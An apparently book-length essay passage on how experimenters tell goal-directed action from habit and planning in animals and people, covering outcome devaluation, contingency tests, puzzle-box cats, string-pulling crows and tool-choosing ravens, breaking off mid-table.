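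After four days of throws to the left, the first throw to the right tested whether Tony was reading the throw or going left out of habit. Tony took eleven minutes to search for the ball. Morgan tried it three more times with similar results, which counts heavily against the idea that Tony was reading the throw. A person in the same position might also set off too early in the wrong direction, but would surely soon think of looking on the other side.

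The dog Tony took a short cut to the right only after Morgan had spent three days throwing the ball just ahead of him so that he could follow it. Tony never learned to tell from the direction of the throw which way the ball would bounce, although Morgan kept trying until the dog died.

The same throw made it less likely that Tony understood how to intercept the ball and more likely that he wanted it. As long as the short cut worked, an observer could have thought that he simply enjoyed running to that spot.

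Thorndike used a similar change with his monkeys, and it supports his conclusion better than their speed of learning does. He taught them pairs of signals, one meaning there was food at the bottom of the cage and the other meaning there was none. After several pairs, he gave them a new one. A monkey that had grasped the principle could have compared the two new signals, worked out which meant food and acted on it. The monkeys did not do this. They may have failed for some other reason, such as not noticing how the new signals differed, but the test did require more than repeating a successful act.

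Changing the conditions can also provide evidence for a more sophisticated explanation of an animal's behaviour. The mice in the labyrinth might have been following their own scent to the water, which would require no memory of the route. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze 180 degrees, and opened one wall and closed another to keep the layout the same. Any scent trail now led to the dead end opposite the water. Three of the four experienced mice tested went to the water on their first entry without visiting that dead end, and the fourth visited it once first. The mice did notice the change. For an hour or more they visited the dead end nearly twice as often as before, and they collected water at about 70 per cent of their earlier rate.

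This makes it very unlikely that the mice depended on scent, at least after several hours of practice. They could still have memorised a series of turns, because the same turns led to the water after the rotation. To test for this, an experimenter would have to start the mouse somewhere else or block the usual route.

An observer can often work out beforehand which change will be most informative. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes a maze optimised to show whether a mouse is heading in the general direction of the goal or using its knowledge of how the passages connect. The two strategies would produce much the same path in an open space, but in this maze they diverge at many junctions, so an observer can learn something from each choice the mouse makes. Repeated trials are valuable here because the two explanations predict different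 behaviour.

### The cats and the pole

In the 1940s the psychologists Edwin Guthrie and George Horton put cats into a glass-fronted puzzle box with a slender upright pole that opened the door when moved. They recorded about 800 escapes, in which the cats often repeated much the same rubbing movement against the pole. They took this as a learned way of getting out, and Guthrie thought it supported his theory that an animal tends to repeat whatever movement it was making when it last left a situation.

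The two men also filmed the cats. *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)*, a page on the website Cinema Cats, describes a small tabby that has learned fairly well by its fifteenth trial to rub the pole to get out. The reviewer found it difficult to tell whether the cat knows that this opens the door or just happens to do it.

In 1979 Moore and Stuttard argued for a third possibility, that Guthrie and Horton's cats had been greeting their observers. Cats often rub their heads and flanks on objects when they greet people. The rubbing did open the door, but that may not have been why the cats did it. Hundreds of careful observations could not reveal this mistake, because an observer was present each time.

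Imada, Tsukahara and Imada (1987), in *An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats*, put four cats in a cage with a slender upright rod and compared their behaviour with an observer present and absent. One cat rubbed the rod frequently when the observer was there, but not when she was away. A second cat played with the rod with its paws and rubbed mostly on the netting at the front of the cage. The other two sat still in a back corner. In a second experiment, the first two cats moved around the cage as the observer changed position, to stay as close to her as they could.

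Imada and colleagues concluded that the pole-pressing was an innate response to a person's presence. Their results are fairly weak support for such a general claim, since only one of the four cats behaved as it most directly predicts. Greeting and learning could also both have contributed in the original box. A cat might first rub the pole to greet someone and later rub it partly because the door had opened. But Imada and colleagues made the right comparison, which Guthrie and Horton's 800 escapes do not include.

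The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cat trying to get out rubs the pole on 80 per cent of trials whether or not anyone is there. A cat greeting people rubs it on 80 per cent of trials when someone is there and 10 per cent when nobody is.

| What happens | Probability if the cat wants to get out | Probability if it is greeting | Likelihood ratio for getting out |
|---|---|---|---|
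| It rubs once with an observer present | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| It rubs on every one of 10 trials with an observer present | 0.8¹⁰ | 0.8¹⁰ | 1 |
| It rubs once with nobody present | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| It does not rub, with nobody present | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

Repeating the trial with an observer present adds almost no evidence about the cat's end, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The likelihood ratio would still be 1 after 800 such trials. One trial with a hidden camera and no observer would shift the odds considerably, whichever way it came out. If the cat rubbed when alone, that trial would not show whether it was acting from habit. Experimenters test for habit by changing how much the animal wants the outcome.

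### What infants expect

Infants cannot say what they think an agent is trying to do, but experimenters can measure how long they look. In the classic use of this method, which Moore and Kuchibhotla mention, five-month-olds look longer if a screen lifts and the object behind it has vanished, as if this surprised them. This suggests that they expect a hidden object to still exist. Reaching alone would suggest otherwise, because babies do not usually reach for a hidden object until they are about eight months old.

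In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a column to reach a large circle, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. Then they took the column away. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, even though they had already seen the jump many times and infants usually prefer to look at something new. Other infants had first seen the circle make the same jump when the column was not in its way, and they did not look longer at the jump in the test.

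The first group probably expected the small circle to reach the large one by the most direct route available. If so, they had formed this expectation while watching the same scene repeatedly. That scene was informative because the obstacle gave the circle a reason to jump. By removing the obstacle, the experimenters could test whether the infants expected the same movement or the same result.

An earlier study found that 6.5-month-old infants attributed goals to a person and a humanlike robot but not to a moving box. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Gergely Csibra (2008) showed infants, before the test, a box that took slightly different efficient routes to its target. These infants did seem to attribute a goal to the box. The two studies may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that variation in the route can matter more to infants than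 whether the agent looks alive.

Adults look for the same kind of evidence when they block an animal's path and see whether it finds another route. This evidence can mislead them too. The circle and the box didn't want or anticipate anything, and someone else had chosen every path they took.

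## How do experimenters tell an act done for its outcome from a habit?

If someone blocks a dog's usual path to a bowl of food and the dog takes another path, it may be going for the food, or the barrier may have triggered a second habit. To tell these apart, an experimenter can leave the usual path open and change how much the dog wants the food or whether taking the path gets it food.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended two criteria they had proposed in 1990. They held that we should explain an animal's act by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the act depends on a belief about what it causes and a desire for that result. Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. To meet both criteria, it must press partly because it believes pressing produces pellets and partly because it wants pellets now. Experimenters call such an act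 a goal-directed action. If the rat presses only because it is in front of a lever that has produced pellets before, as the law of effect would predict, then pressing is a habit.

### Making the food unwanted

Edward Tolman's laboratory tried an early version of the desire test. Rats ran through a maze nine times to a reward of bran mash. On the tenth run they found sunflower seed, which they liked less, and on the eleventh they ran more slowly. They seem to have learned to expect bran mash. But they found the seed at the end of a run, so it might have weakened the running directly, without any expectation. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, raises this problem for several early studies in which animals found the changed reward in the maze itself.

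Outcome devaluation avoids the problem. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter feeds the rat pellets and makes it sick with lithium chloride, until it refuses them. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and counts its presses.

Sickness has never followed a press, so it cannot have weakened the habit of pressing. A rat that presses from habit should therefore press as usual at first. But a rat that presses for the pellets can combine what it learned in different places, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting, and press less.

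The last stage must be unrewarded because, if the lever still delivered pellets, even a rat pressing purely from habit would find them disgusting and soon learn to press less. Without pellets, any immediate effect of the devaluation has to come from what the rat already knew.

Every rat presses less once the food stops, however, so a fall in pressing does not by itself show that a rat was pressing for the food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less than the control group in an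 unrewarded test. A later test confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong, so the difference was not just a general effect of having been sick.

Robert Rescorla and Ruth Colwill made the comparison within each rat. As Blaisdell describes it, a rat might press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for pellets. After the experimenters paired one of these foods with a mild toxin, the rat cut back on the act that had earned that food but not on the other, so it must have learned which act went with which food.

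Letting an animal eat its fill of a food is a gentler way to devalue it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice earned a liquid food of one flavour by pressing a lever. They had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour before one test and on a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. They had eaten similar amounts both times, so general fullness does not explain the difference.

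These experiments are good evidence for the desire criterion, but they leave some doubt about the belief criterion. The sight of the lever might remind a rat of the food that made it sick and keep it away, even if the rat does not know what pressing does. Testing two acts does not completely remove this doubt, because a lever and a chain are different objects and each could remind the rat of the food paired with it.

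### Changing what the act does

To test the belief, an experimenter leaves the food as attractive as before and changes how far it depends on the act. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use a standard measure of this dependence:

ΔP = P(outcome if the agent acts) − P(outcome if it does not)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds when it presses and in none of the others, so ΔP is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 10% of the seconds when the rat does not press, and ΔP falls to 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so it continues to strengthen the habit. But pressing no longer gets the rat any extra food, and a rat that knows this can stop pressing without losing any.

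The free pellets also fill the rat up, which could by itself reduce its pressing. Experimenters can test for this by training the rat to perform two acts, each for a different food, and then giving away only one of the foods. If the rat cuts back mainly on the act that earns the free food, general fullness cannot fully explain the drop.

An omission schedule is a more drastic change, because acting now prevents the food. Blaisdell describes an experiment by Peter Holland in which food followed a tone unless the rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats came to approach the tray anyway, which looked like an attempt to get the food even though it prevented the food from coming.

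Heyes and Dickinson published a similar record of one pigeon. A small visual signal had reliably come before food, and the pigeon pecked at it. They then cancelled the food on every trial in which it pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, so food again followed the signal, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

The record was a reply to the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff, who had suggested that an animal on an omission schedule might reasonably keep believing that its act works. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept approaching a food bowl although they had to move away from it to eat. They still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a mistaken belief. This explanation is reasonable for the chicks but doesn't fit the pigeon, which resumed pecking after getting food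 for *not* pecking. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, those trials should have weakened the belief.

The pigeon's pecking was not a habit in the sense used here either, since success did not maintain it. Psychologists call such behaviour Pavlovian: the signal attracts the animal because food follows the signal, regardless of what the animal's response achieves. Together, the two tests can therefore help to separate acts done for their outcome, habits and Pavlovian responses.

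| Why the animal acts | If the food becomes unwanted and the test is unrewarded | If acting now prevents the food |
|---|---|---|
| It knows what the act brings, and wants that | It acts less from the start | It stops once it notices the change |
| It has a habit | It carries on at first | It carries on for a time, then gradually stops |
| A signal of food attracts it | It may act less, because the signal now goes with a disgusting food | It may stop and start as the food disappears and returns |

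### How a goal-directed action becomes a habit

A rat that passes the devaluation test early in training can fail it later. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but go on pressing for it after extensive training. They credit Dickinson and his colleagues, including Christopher Adams, with the first demonstrations of this. The rat may press for the food at first, but eventually being at the lever is enough to make it press.

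Dickinson suggested in 1985 that this change happens because a well-trained animal no longer experiences how changes in its behaviour go with changes in its rewards. If the rat presses at the same high rate all day, it never finds out what happens when it presses less. He argued that the amount of training does not cause the change by itself.

Under some reward schedules, the connection between how fast a rat presses and how much food it gets is also weak from the start. If a lever delivers a pellet for every 20 presses, a rat that doubles its rate from 60 to 120 presses a minute gets six pellets a minute instead of three. If a pellet instead becomes available about every 30 seconds and the next press collects it, the rat gets about two pellets a minute at either rate. On Dickinson's account, a rat should form a habit sooner under the second schedule, and he reported that limited training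 with this weak connection did favour habits.

His account also fits a finding that de Wit and colleagues mention. Rats that have a choice between two acts during training can remain goal-directed even after extensive training. A rat that switches between a lever and a chain has regular periods of not pressing the lever, so it has more chance to notice what pressing it does.

Extensive training does not always produce a habit, even in rats, as Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. The rate of reward may matter too. In the first experiment of *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats that could earn food every 90 seconds on average still responded to devaluation, whereas those that could earn it every 15 seconds did not. But the 15-second schedule also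 gave the rats more food in total, so this experiment alone cannot show that the rate made the difference.

A rat that is not acting from habit can also fail the test, because it may not yet know that its desires have changed. Blaisdell notes that devaluation usually reduces pressing only if the rat has encountered the food again since the treatment. Heyes and Dickinson illustrate how this could mislead an experimenter with Dickinson's thirsty rats, which had to drink the sugar solution while thirsty before they favoured the chain.

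### Trying to give people habits

Habits can be hard to produce in a laboratory, even though everyone has them. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to make people less sensitive to devaluation by training them for longer, and failed each time.

In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on that side. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students it was safe. The students reduced their pressing for the safe wrist by 74 per cent on average, and for the other wrist by only 2 per cent. Extra practice made no statistically significant difference to how well they distinguished between the two wrists. In a second experiment, with loud noises instead of shocks, some people practised 96 times with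 each signal over two days and still adjusted about as well as people who had practised four times.

The last two experiments were attempts to repeat the only human study in which longer training had produced a habit. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but people with three days kept pressing. de Wit and colleagues could not reproduce this difference. In their final attempt, the three-day group averaged about 11,400 presses during training and the one-day group about 2,100, but the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation.

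Two later replications also found no effect of extra training on average. But most people in both groups had hardly cut back on pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack, and the researchers proposed that the task produces habits so quickly that one day is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps because they had stopped eating before they were full or were saving food for later. If so, their pressing was goal-directed, and the experimenters mistook it for a habit.

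To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. After one or three days of training, one of the rewards began to cost people money, which made it harder to go on wanting than a devalued snack. The length of training again made no difference among the 107 people they analysed, but this time most people stopped working for the devalued reward. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who carried on, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found a similar relationship when they reanalysed the data from the two replications. This is fairly strong evidence that the snack studies overcounted habits, although the reanalysis was not preregistered.

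Molinero and colleagues tested for habits by changing the link between act and outcome. People saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. During training, a press won coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing won nothing. In the test, a press still won with probability 0.6, but not pressing won with probability 0.9. Someone who pressed throughout a two-minute test would win about 72 times, while someone who never pressed would win about 108 times.

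In the first of the three experiments, 50 people had 24 blocks of training with one shape and six with another. When the link changed, their rate of pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for the more practised shape, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. People adjusted less well in the second experiment, but again about equally for both shapes, and the third found no effect of extra practice. People also differed widely in whether they noticed the change, and someone who hadn't noticed would keep pressing even without a habit.

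People may be good at overriding their habits when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people made habitual responses when they had to answer very quickly, but responded correctly when they had longer. But time pressure may not settle the matter. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports different results from a devaluation test and a test in which people had to relearn which response went with which signal. With only two possible responses, it was also hard to tell a habitual slip from a random mistake.

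Laboratory training may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one, with a range from 18 to 254, so three days of key-pressing may be far too few.

An unexpected failure to adjust could therefore mean either that a habit is strong or that goal-directed control is weak, as de Wit and colleagues emphasise in discussing people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The test may also have missed what people knew. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that people whose behaviour had seemed habitual had knowledge of outcomes that could have guided it. Successful adjustment is easier to interpret, because a pure habit would not change when the person merely hears that a reward has become worthless.

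### Two choices in a row

Researchers have also tried to measure habit and planning from ordinary choices, without devaluing any outcome. They distinguish model-free choice, which relies on stored values of acts, from model-based choice, which relies on predictions of what each act would lead to. They often use the two-step task to separate them.

In a simple version, a person first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to room A and right to room B, but each sometimes leads to the other room. Each room may contain a reward, and the better room changes from time to time. The informative trials are those in which a choice leads to the less likely room. Suppose the person chooses left, ends up in B, and finds a reward there. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward and goes left again. A model-based learner switches to right, predicting that it is more likely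 to lead back to B.

| What happened after choosing left | Model-free learner leans towards | Model-based learner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Room A, as usual, with a reward | Left | Left |
| Room B, unusually, with a reward | Left | Right |
| Room A, as usual, with no reward | Right | Right |
| Room B, unusually, with no reward | Right | Left |

A learner could produce the whole right-hand column without predicting anything. It needs only four habits: after a reward in A go left, after a reward in B go right, after no reward in A go right, and after no reward in B go left. These are still responses to a situation, but the situation includes what happened last time.

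Trial and error could teach these habits. Suppose each choice leads to its usual room 70 per cent of the time, and B currently gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and A 20 per cent. Going right is then rewarded with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and going left with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Rewards in B are more common when B is the better room, so going right after a reward in B will be rewarded more often than going left. With enough practice, an animal could learn this habit and look as if it were planning.

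Experimenters could tell them apart by announcing that left now usually leads to B, or by showing the animal this when it isn't choosing. A learner that predicts where its choices lead can switch on its next turn, whereas one with the four habits needs new successes and failures first. The test uses the same logic as devaluation, but changes where the route leads instead of what the reward is worth.

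In people, the planning-like pattern seems to be related to goal-directed control. According to de Wit and colleagues, two studies found that people who showed more model-based choice in the two-step task also adjusted better after devaluation, and a third found a moderate correlation between the two. This makes it less likely that the four habits explain most people's choices, though people who pay more attention might do better on both tasks. In all three studies, model-free choice was unrelated to how people responded to devaluation, so it is doubtful that model-free choice measures habit.

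### Can anyone test this in the wild?

All these tests require a lot of control over the animal. Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain in *Cognitive Ethology* that researchers who study animal minds from an evolutionary point of view prefer near-natural conditions because animals' abilities evolved in response to particular problems. A lever in a bare box may give an animal little chance to use those abilities.

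Allen and Bekoff, in their earlier exchange with Heyes and Dickinson, objected that the two criteria neglected animals' evolutionary history and ecology. They also argued that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for a food that has made it sick, one can always suppose that it does not believe the food caused the sickness, or that it still wants the food for some other reason.

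Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single test is conclusive, and said they had offered the criteria because they were useful in practice. They worried that people find it too easy to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Even a sunflower turning to the light can invite such an explanation, so "in practice, the challenge is to make it go away". A researcher who can always keep the explanation by adding another belief or desire cannot discover that it is wrong.

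Their reply about evolution is more persuasive. Natural selection can fit an animal's behaviour to its usual surroundings so well that it looks rational even if no belief or desire guides it. An animal that approaches food it sees normally gets fed. An observer can tell whether the animal knows what its approach does only when approaching makes the food go away, which rarely happens in nature. For the same reason, they would not accept that a bee has a map that represents the landscape for the bee itself merely because it finds its way home. They wanted evidence that the map controls the bee's behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the map represents.

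Allen and Bekoff also doubted that every belief or desire must lead to a rational act. A dog that expects a walk may bark and spin round, though neither helps bring about the walk. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that such cases could exist, but asked how anyone would distinguish them from behaviour with no belief or desire behind it. Barking alone isn't enough to make that distinction, but there is more evidence of a belief or desire if the dog also fetches its lead, and stops doing so when it is too tired to want a walk.

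This is a reason not to rely on undisturbed observation, but it does not rule out field tests. An experimenter could change the consequences of an act in the animal's habitat. An accident might occasionally do much the same, if someone saw both the accident and the animal's next attempt before it was rewarded.

Suppose that bait from an exposed trap made the Bella Bella wolf sick, and that she later came across the buoy of a submerged trap and left it alone. If wolves that had been sick after eating something else still hauled traps ashore, her leaving the trap would be good evidence that she had been hauling traps for the bait. It would show that, by the time of the test, she knew pulling the line brought her bait. She could still have learned this in the small steps that Artelle and Paquet describe, without a prior plan the first time she succeeded.

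A planned act can also become a habit. Before her first drive to a new job, a woman works out the route on a map. She then drives it every weekday for two years. One Saturday she sets out for the shops and finds herself halfway to the office. She is driving out of habit, and an experimenter who saw only that journey could not know that she had once planned the route.

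## Do animals ever work out the means before acting?

An animal cannot tell an experimenter that it planned its actions, as the woman who worked out her drive to a new job on a map could, so anyone who thinks it had a fore-plan needs other evidence. An animal that plans should sometimes solve a problem the first time it encounters one of that kind, because it can reject bad ideas without trying them. It may also prepare for a situation that has not arisen yet. Experimenters who record from its brain may even find activity that represents the path it is about to take.

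All of this evidence has simpler explanations. An animal may solve a new problem with acts it learned elsewhere, or pick up a tool for later because that tool has helped it get food before. Brain activity that traces a path may be a memory of an old journey.

### Sudden solutions

Wolfgang Köhler gave his chimpanzees problems in which they could see everything they needed. Fruit might hang out of reach with a box nearby, or lie outside the bars with a stick in the cage. A chimpanzee would often reach for the fruit in vain, and later go straight to the box or stick and use it. Köhler called this insight. He thought a genuine solution comes suddenly and runs smoothly from start to finish, whereas a lucky one is a string of unconnected movements.

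Earlier experience with sticks may have helped Köhler's chimpanzees a good deal. In 1945 Herbert Birch reported on young chimpanzees, most of which had rarely handled sticks. Most failed to rake in food with a stick. After he gave them sticks to play with for three days, they all solved the problem quickly.

Playing with sticks clearly helped, but it could have done so in two ways. A chimpanzee might have happened to sweep something towards itself in play, and so learned the solution by trial and error. Or it might have learned what sticks are like, which it would need to know to imagine using one. Birch's result counts against the view that insight needs no experience, but it doesn't rule out planning, which also needs experience.

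Robert Epstein and his colleagues had more control over what their animals had learned. They trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a fixed box and peck a small toy banana above it. Then they hung the banana out of reach and put the box somewhere else. The pigeons had never pushed a box in order to climb on it, but after some hesitation they pushed it under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Their 1984 paper *'Insight' in the pigeon*, quoted in *The irreconcilability of insight*, claims that "the suddenness, directness and continuousness of the performances" met Köhler's criteria.

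A chain of habits could explain this. The pigeon has learned to push the box towards a target, and the banana is the most target-like thing it can see. Once the box is under the banana, the scene looks like the one in which the pigeon learned to climb and peck. Each act creates the situation that triggers the next, so the pigeon does not have to represent the whole series before it starts.

If a chain of habits can produce a sudden, smooth solution, suddenness and smoothness are weak evidence of a plan. An observer would need to know which acts the animal had already learned, and Köhler usually didn't. The pigeons may still have had a plan, and Köhler's chimpanzees may have solved their problems differently.

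### Pulling up a string

Meat hanging from a perch on a long string looks like a better test, because no single act gets the bird any food. The bird has to reach down, pull up a loop of string, step on the loop to hold it, and repeat this several times. If it doesn't step on the loop, the meat drops back. Even so, some parrots and members of the crow family succeed almost at once. Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara (2021), in *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)*, gave the problem to 12 cockatoos for the first time, and seven got the reward on their first attempt.

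One explanation is that the bird imagines that pulling the string would bring the food closer. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* points out that a bird that can do this should also be able to choose the one of two strings that has food attached, without learning by trial and error.

Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, proposed that a bird could use feedback to pull up meat on a string without a plan, needing only to notice that what it just did has helped. A bird interested in the meat pecks and tugs at the string. The meat moves closer, which is itself rewarding, so the bird tugs again. Eventually it steps on the string after a pull, which keeps the meat from falling. That is rewarding too, so the bird repeats the pull and the step.

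Learning from feedback can happen fast enough to look like insight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crow must pull a string and step on it five times in a row to get the meat, and that after each pull it has an even chance of stepping on the string. Without feedback, it will manage five in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.03. If seeing the meat stay closer after the first success raises the chance of each later one to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 0.33. About one crow in three would then succeed on its first run of pulls without having imagined the result beforehand.

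To test the idea, Taylor and colleagues made it harder for New Caledonian crows to see what their pulls achieved. They caught 12 wild crows and divided them into three groups of four. The first group began with an ordinary string, and three of the four got the meat on their first trial. Two of those three only pulled the string and stepped on it. The crows then had to pull a string up through a three-centimetre hole in a sheet of plywood. They could see the meat only from directly above the hole, and from there it moved straight towards them, which made it hard to judge whether it was getting closer.

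The crows did much worse with the hole, even though the string worked exactly as before. A crow that had imagined how pulling works should have been able to carry on. With the ordinary string, after their first success at pulling and stepping, the crows had followed 96 per cent of their pulls with a step. With the hole, this fell to 56 per cent, and they made ten times as many errors. They made errors in 63 per cent of the pull-steps they attempted without first looking down the hole, and in 9 per cent of those they attempted after looking.

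All four crows got worse, but four birds are too few for any result on this test to meet the usual standard of 0.05. If the hole had made no difference, the chance that all four would get worse is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and this is the lowest value the test can give with four birds.

The crows may also have done badly because they were clumsy rather than because they didn't understand the task. A crow may need to look in order to put its foot in the right place, and even people who understand a task may do it badly if they can't see their hands. But clumsiness does not easily explain the crows' most common error, which was to stop after one pull-step, close to the hole, where they could have looked down at the meat. A crow that expected to need several pull-steps would have had little reason to stop then, but one that was relying on the sight of the meat coming closer might well stop if it couldn't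 tell that the meat had moved.

The other two groups had never pulled up food on a string. In one group, only one crow, Angel, solved the problem with the hole. She first got the meat on her fifth trial, after 40 pulls, and improved gradually. Another crow, Español, pulled 188 times and never stepped on the string. The last group had a mirror beside the apparatus that gave them a side view of the meat. Two of those four succeeded, with about as few errors as the experienced crows. The feedback explanation predicts that the mirror would help, but two successes against one is very little evidence. One of the two successful mirror crows, Slevin, also got the meat twice with his back to the mirror.

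Taylor and colleagues said their results raise the possibility that string pulling depends on feedback, and that seems about right. The experiment makes it less likely that these crows had worked out the whole procedure beforehand. The crows had also lived with string tied between their perches for three days, and nobody knew what they had pulled on in the wild.

Feedback alone does not explain why species differ so much. Goldfinches and siskins can learn from rewards, and both hold down food with their feet in the wild. Yet Taylor and colleagues reported that only 6 per cent of goldfinches and 35 per cent of siskins solved the ordinary problem within an hour. They suggested that crows and parrots have larger brain areas for linking what they see with what they do, and so notice more quickly which acts are helping. This addition to the theory may be true, but the experiment did not test it.

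### Crossed strings

Another approach is to test whether an animal knows which string the food is on. When two strings hung side by side, one with meat and the other with a rock, the 12 crows chose the meat in 91 per cent of trials. They did almost as well when the strings slanted so that the end of the wrong string was directly above the meat. But when the strings crossed, they did no better than chance, choosing correctly in 44 per cent of trials with two white strings and 55 per cent with one white and one blue. With strings of different patterns they were right in only 33 per cent of trials, because they preferred the string directly above the meat.

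Dogs make similar mistakes. In one set of experiments, dogs could see a treat behind a barrier and get it by pulling a string with a wooden block on the near end. They succeeded when the string ran straight ahead of them. When it ran at an angle, they usually pawed or mouthed at the part of the barrier nearest the treat, and when two strings crossed they tended to pull the wrong one.

The crows and dogs could still have had a plan, because a plan can contain a mistake. A crow might imagine pulling the string above the meat and wrongly expect the meat to rise. The trials with crossed strings show more clearly that these animals did not follow the string from one end to the other, and so did not understand what connected their pulling to the food. They could have learned more with time. The crows chose correctly in 38 per cent of their first five trials with crossed strings and 58 per cent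 of their last five.

Even insects can learn to pull strings. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) gave bumblebees a reward they could reach only by pulling a string. Only a small minority solved the problem unaided, but most learned when the experimenters trained them in steps, and others learned by watching a trained bee. In a five-minute test, 2 of 25 untrained bees succeeded, as did 15 of 25 that had watched a trained bee, figures the researchers confirmed in their *Correction* (2016).

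The bees that watched, like the quail at the treadle, had copied a means and did not have to work it out. They also do not seem to understand the string. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks* reports that bees need experience to tell a joined string from a cut one, and that they do it by matching what they see to a learned image. So we can learn little about whether an animal had a fore-plan from its success in pulling strings, however quick.

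### Choosing a tool for later

Gulz (1991), in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, illustrates planning with two friends, Anita and Irene, on the last evening of a holiday. Irene feels like going out and goes. Anita is not tired either, but she stays in because they have to get up early and she expects to be tired the next day. Gulz found it hard to imagine a dog or a chimpanzee planning its evening. An animal would be doing something like what Anita did if it did something now that was useful only under conditions that did not exist yet.

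Some of the best-known candidates for planning are birds that hide food and recover it later. But a species that depends on hidden food may have evolved special habits or memories for hiding and finding it, which would make its behaviour weak evidence of a general ability to plan. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore tested ravens with two tasks that ravens are unlikely to have evolved for. The ravens got food by dropping a stone into an apparatus in one task and by giving a person a bottle cap in the other.

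*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes how these tests worked. The ravens first learned to use the stone and the bottle cap, with at least 35 practice trials for the cap. They also played with other objects that never brought them a reward. They then had to choose between the useful object and three of the useless ones, 15 minutes before they could use their choice, or 17 hours before in one experiment. In some tests they could also take a small piece of food straight away. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than expected by chance, and mostly ignored the food.

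Critics, including Jonathan Redshaw and his colleagues, replied that the ravens might have chosen the stone or the cap simply because it had often led to food. The same doubt applies to apes. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orang-utans could choose an object and exchange it for food after a long delay, which an earlier study had suggested they could not do. But the paper acknowledges that the apes might have picked the object because it had brought them rewards, and only later, when they met a person, done what they had learned to do with it.

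Lind tested whether this kind of learning would be enough. He simulated the raven experiments, and a 2006 study of bonobos and orang-utans by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, with a model that cannot imagine anything. The model stores a value for each act in each situation, and updates it after the act:

new value of act = old value + 0.2 × (reward + value of the next situation − old value)

It also stores a value for each situation, and updates that in the same way:

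new value of situation = old value + 0.2 × (reward + value of the next situation − old value)

Suppose the large reward is worth 6, acts start with a value of 1 and situations with a value of 0. A raven picks up a cap, meets a person, hands over the cap and eats. The value of handing it over rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2, and the value of meeting the person rises from 0 to 1.2. The value of picking up the cap falls at first, to 0.8, because no food came directly after it and meeting a person was not yet worth anything. The next time the raven picks up a cap, the value of doing so begins to rise, because meeting a person is now worth 1.2. The value of the food thus passes back, step by step, to acts that come long before it.

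The model then selects an act at random, with each act's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The table applies Lind's settings, without the small penalty he gave each act, to a simple case in which a raven chooses among a cap and three useless objects. In every row but the first, the raven has already tried each useless object five times, which lowers the value of picking one up from 1 to 0.33.

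| What the simulated raven has experienced | Value of picking up the cap | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 0.25 |
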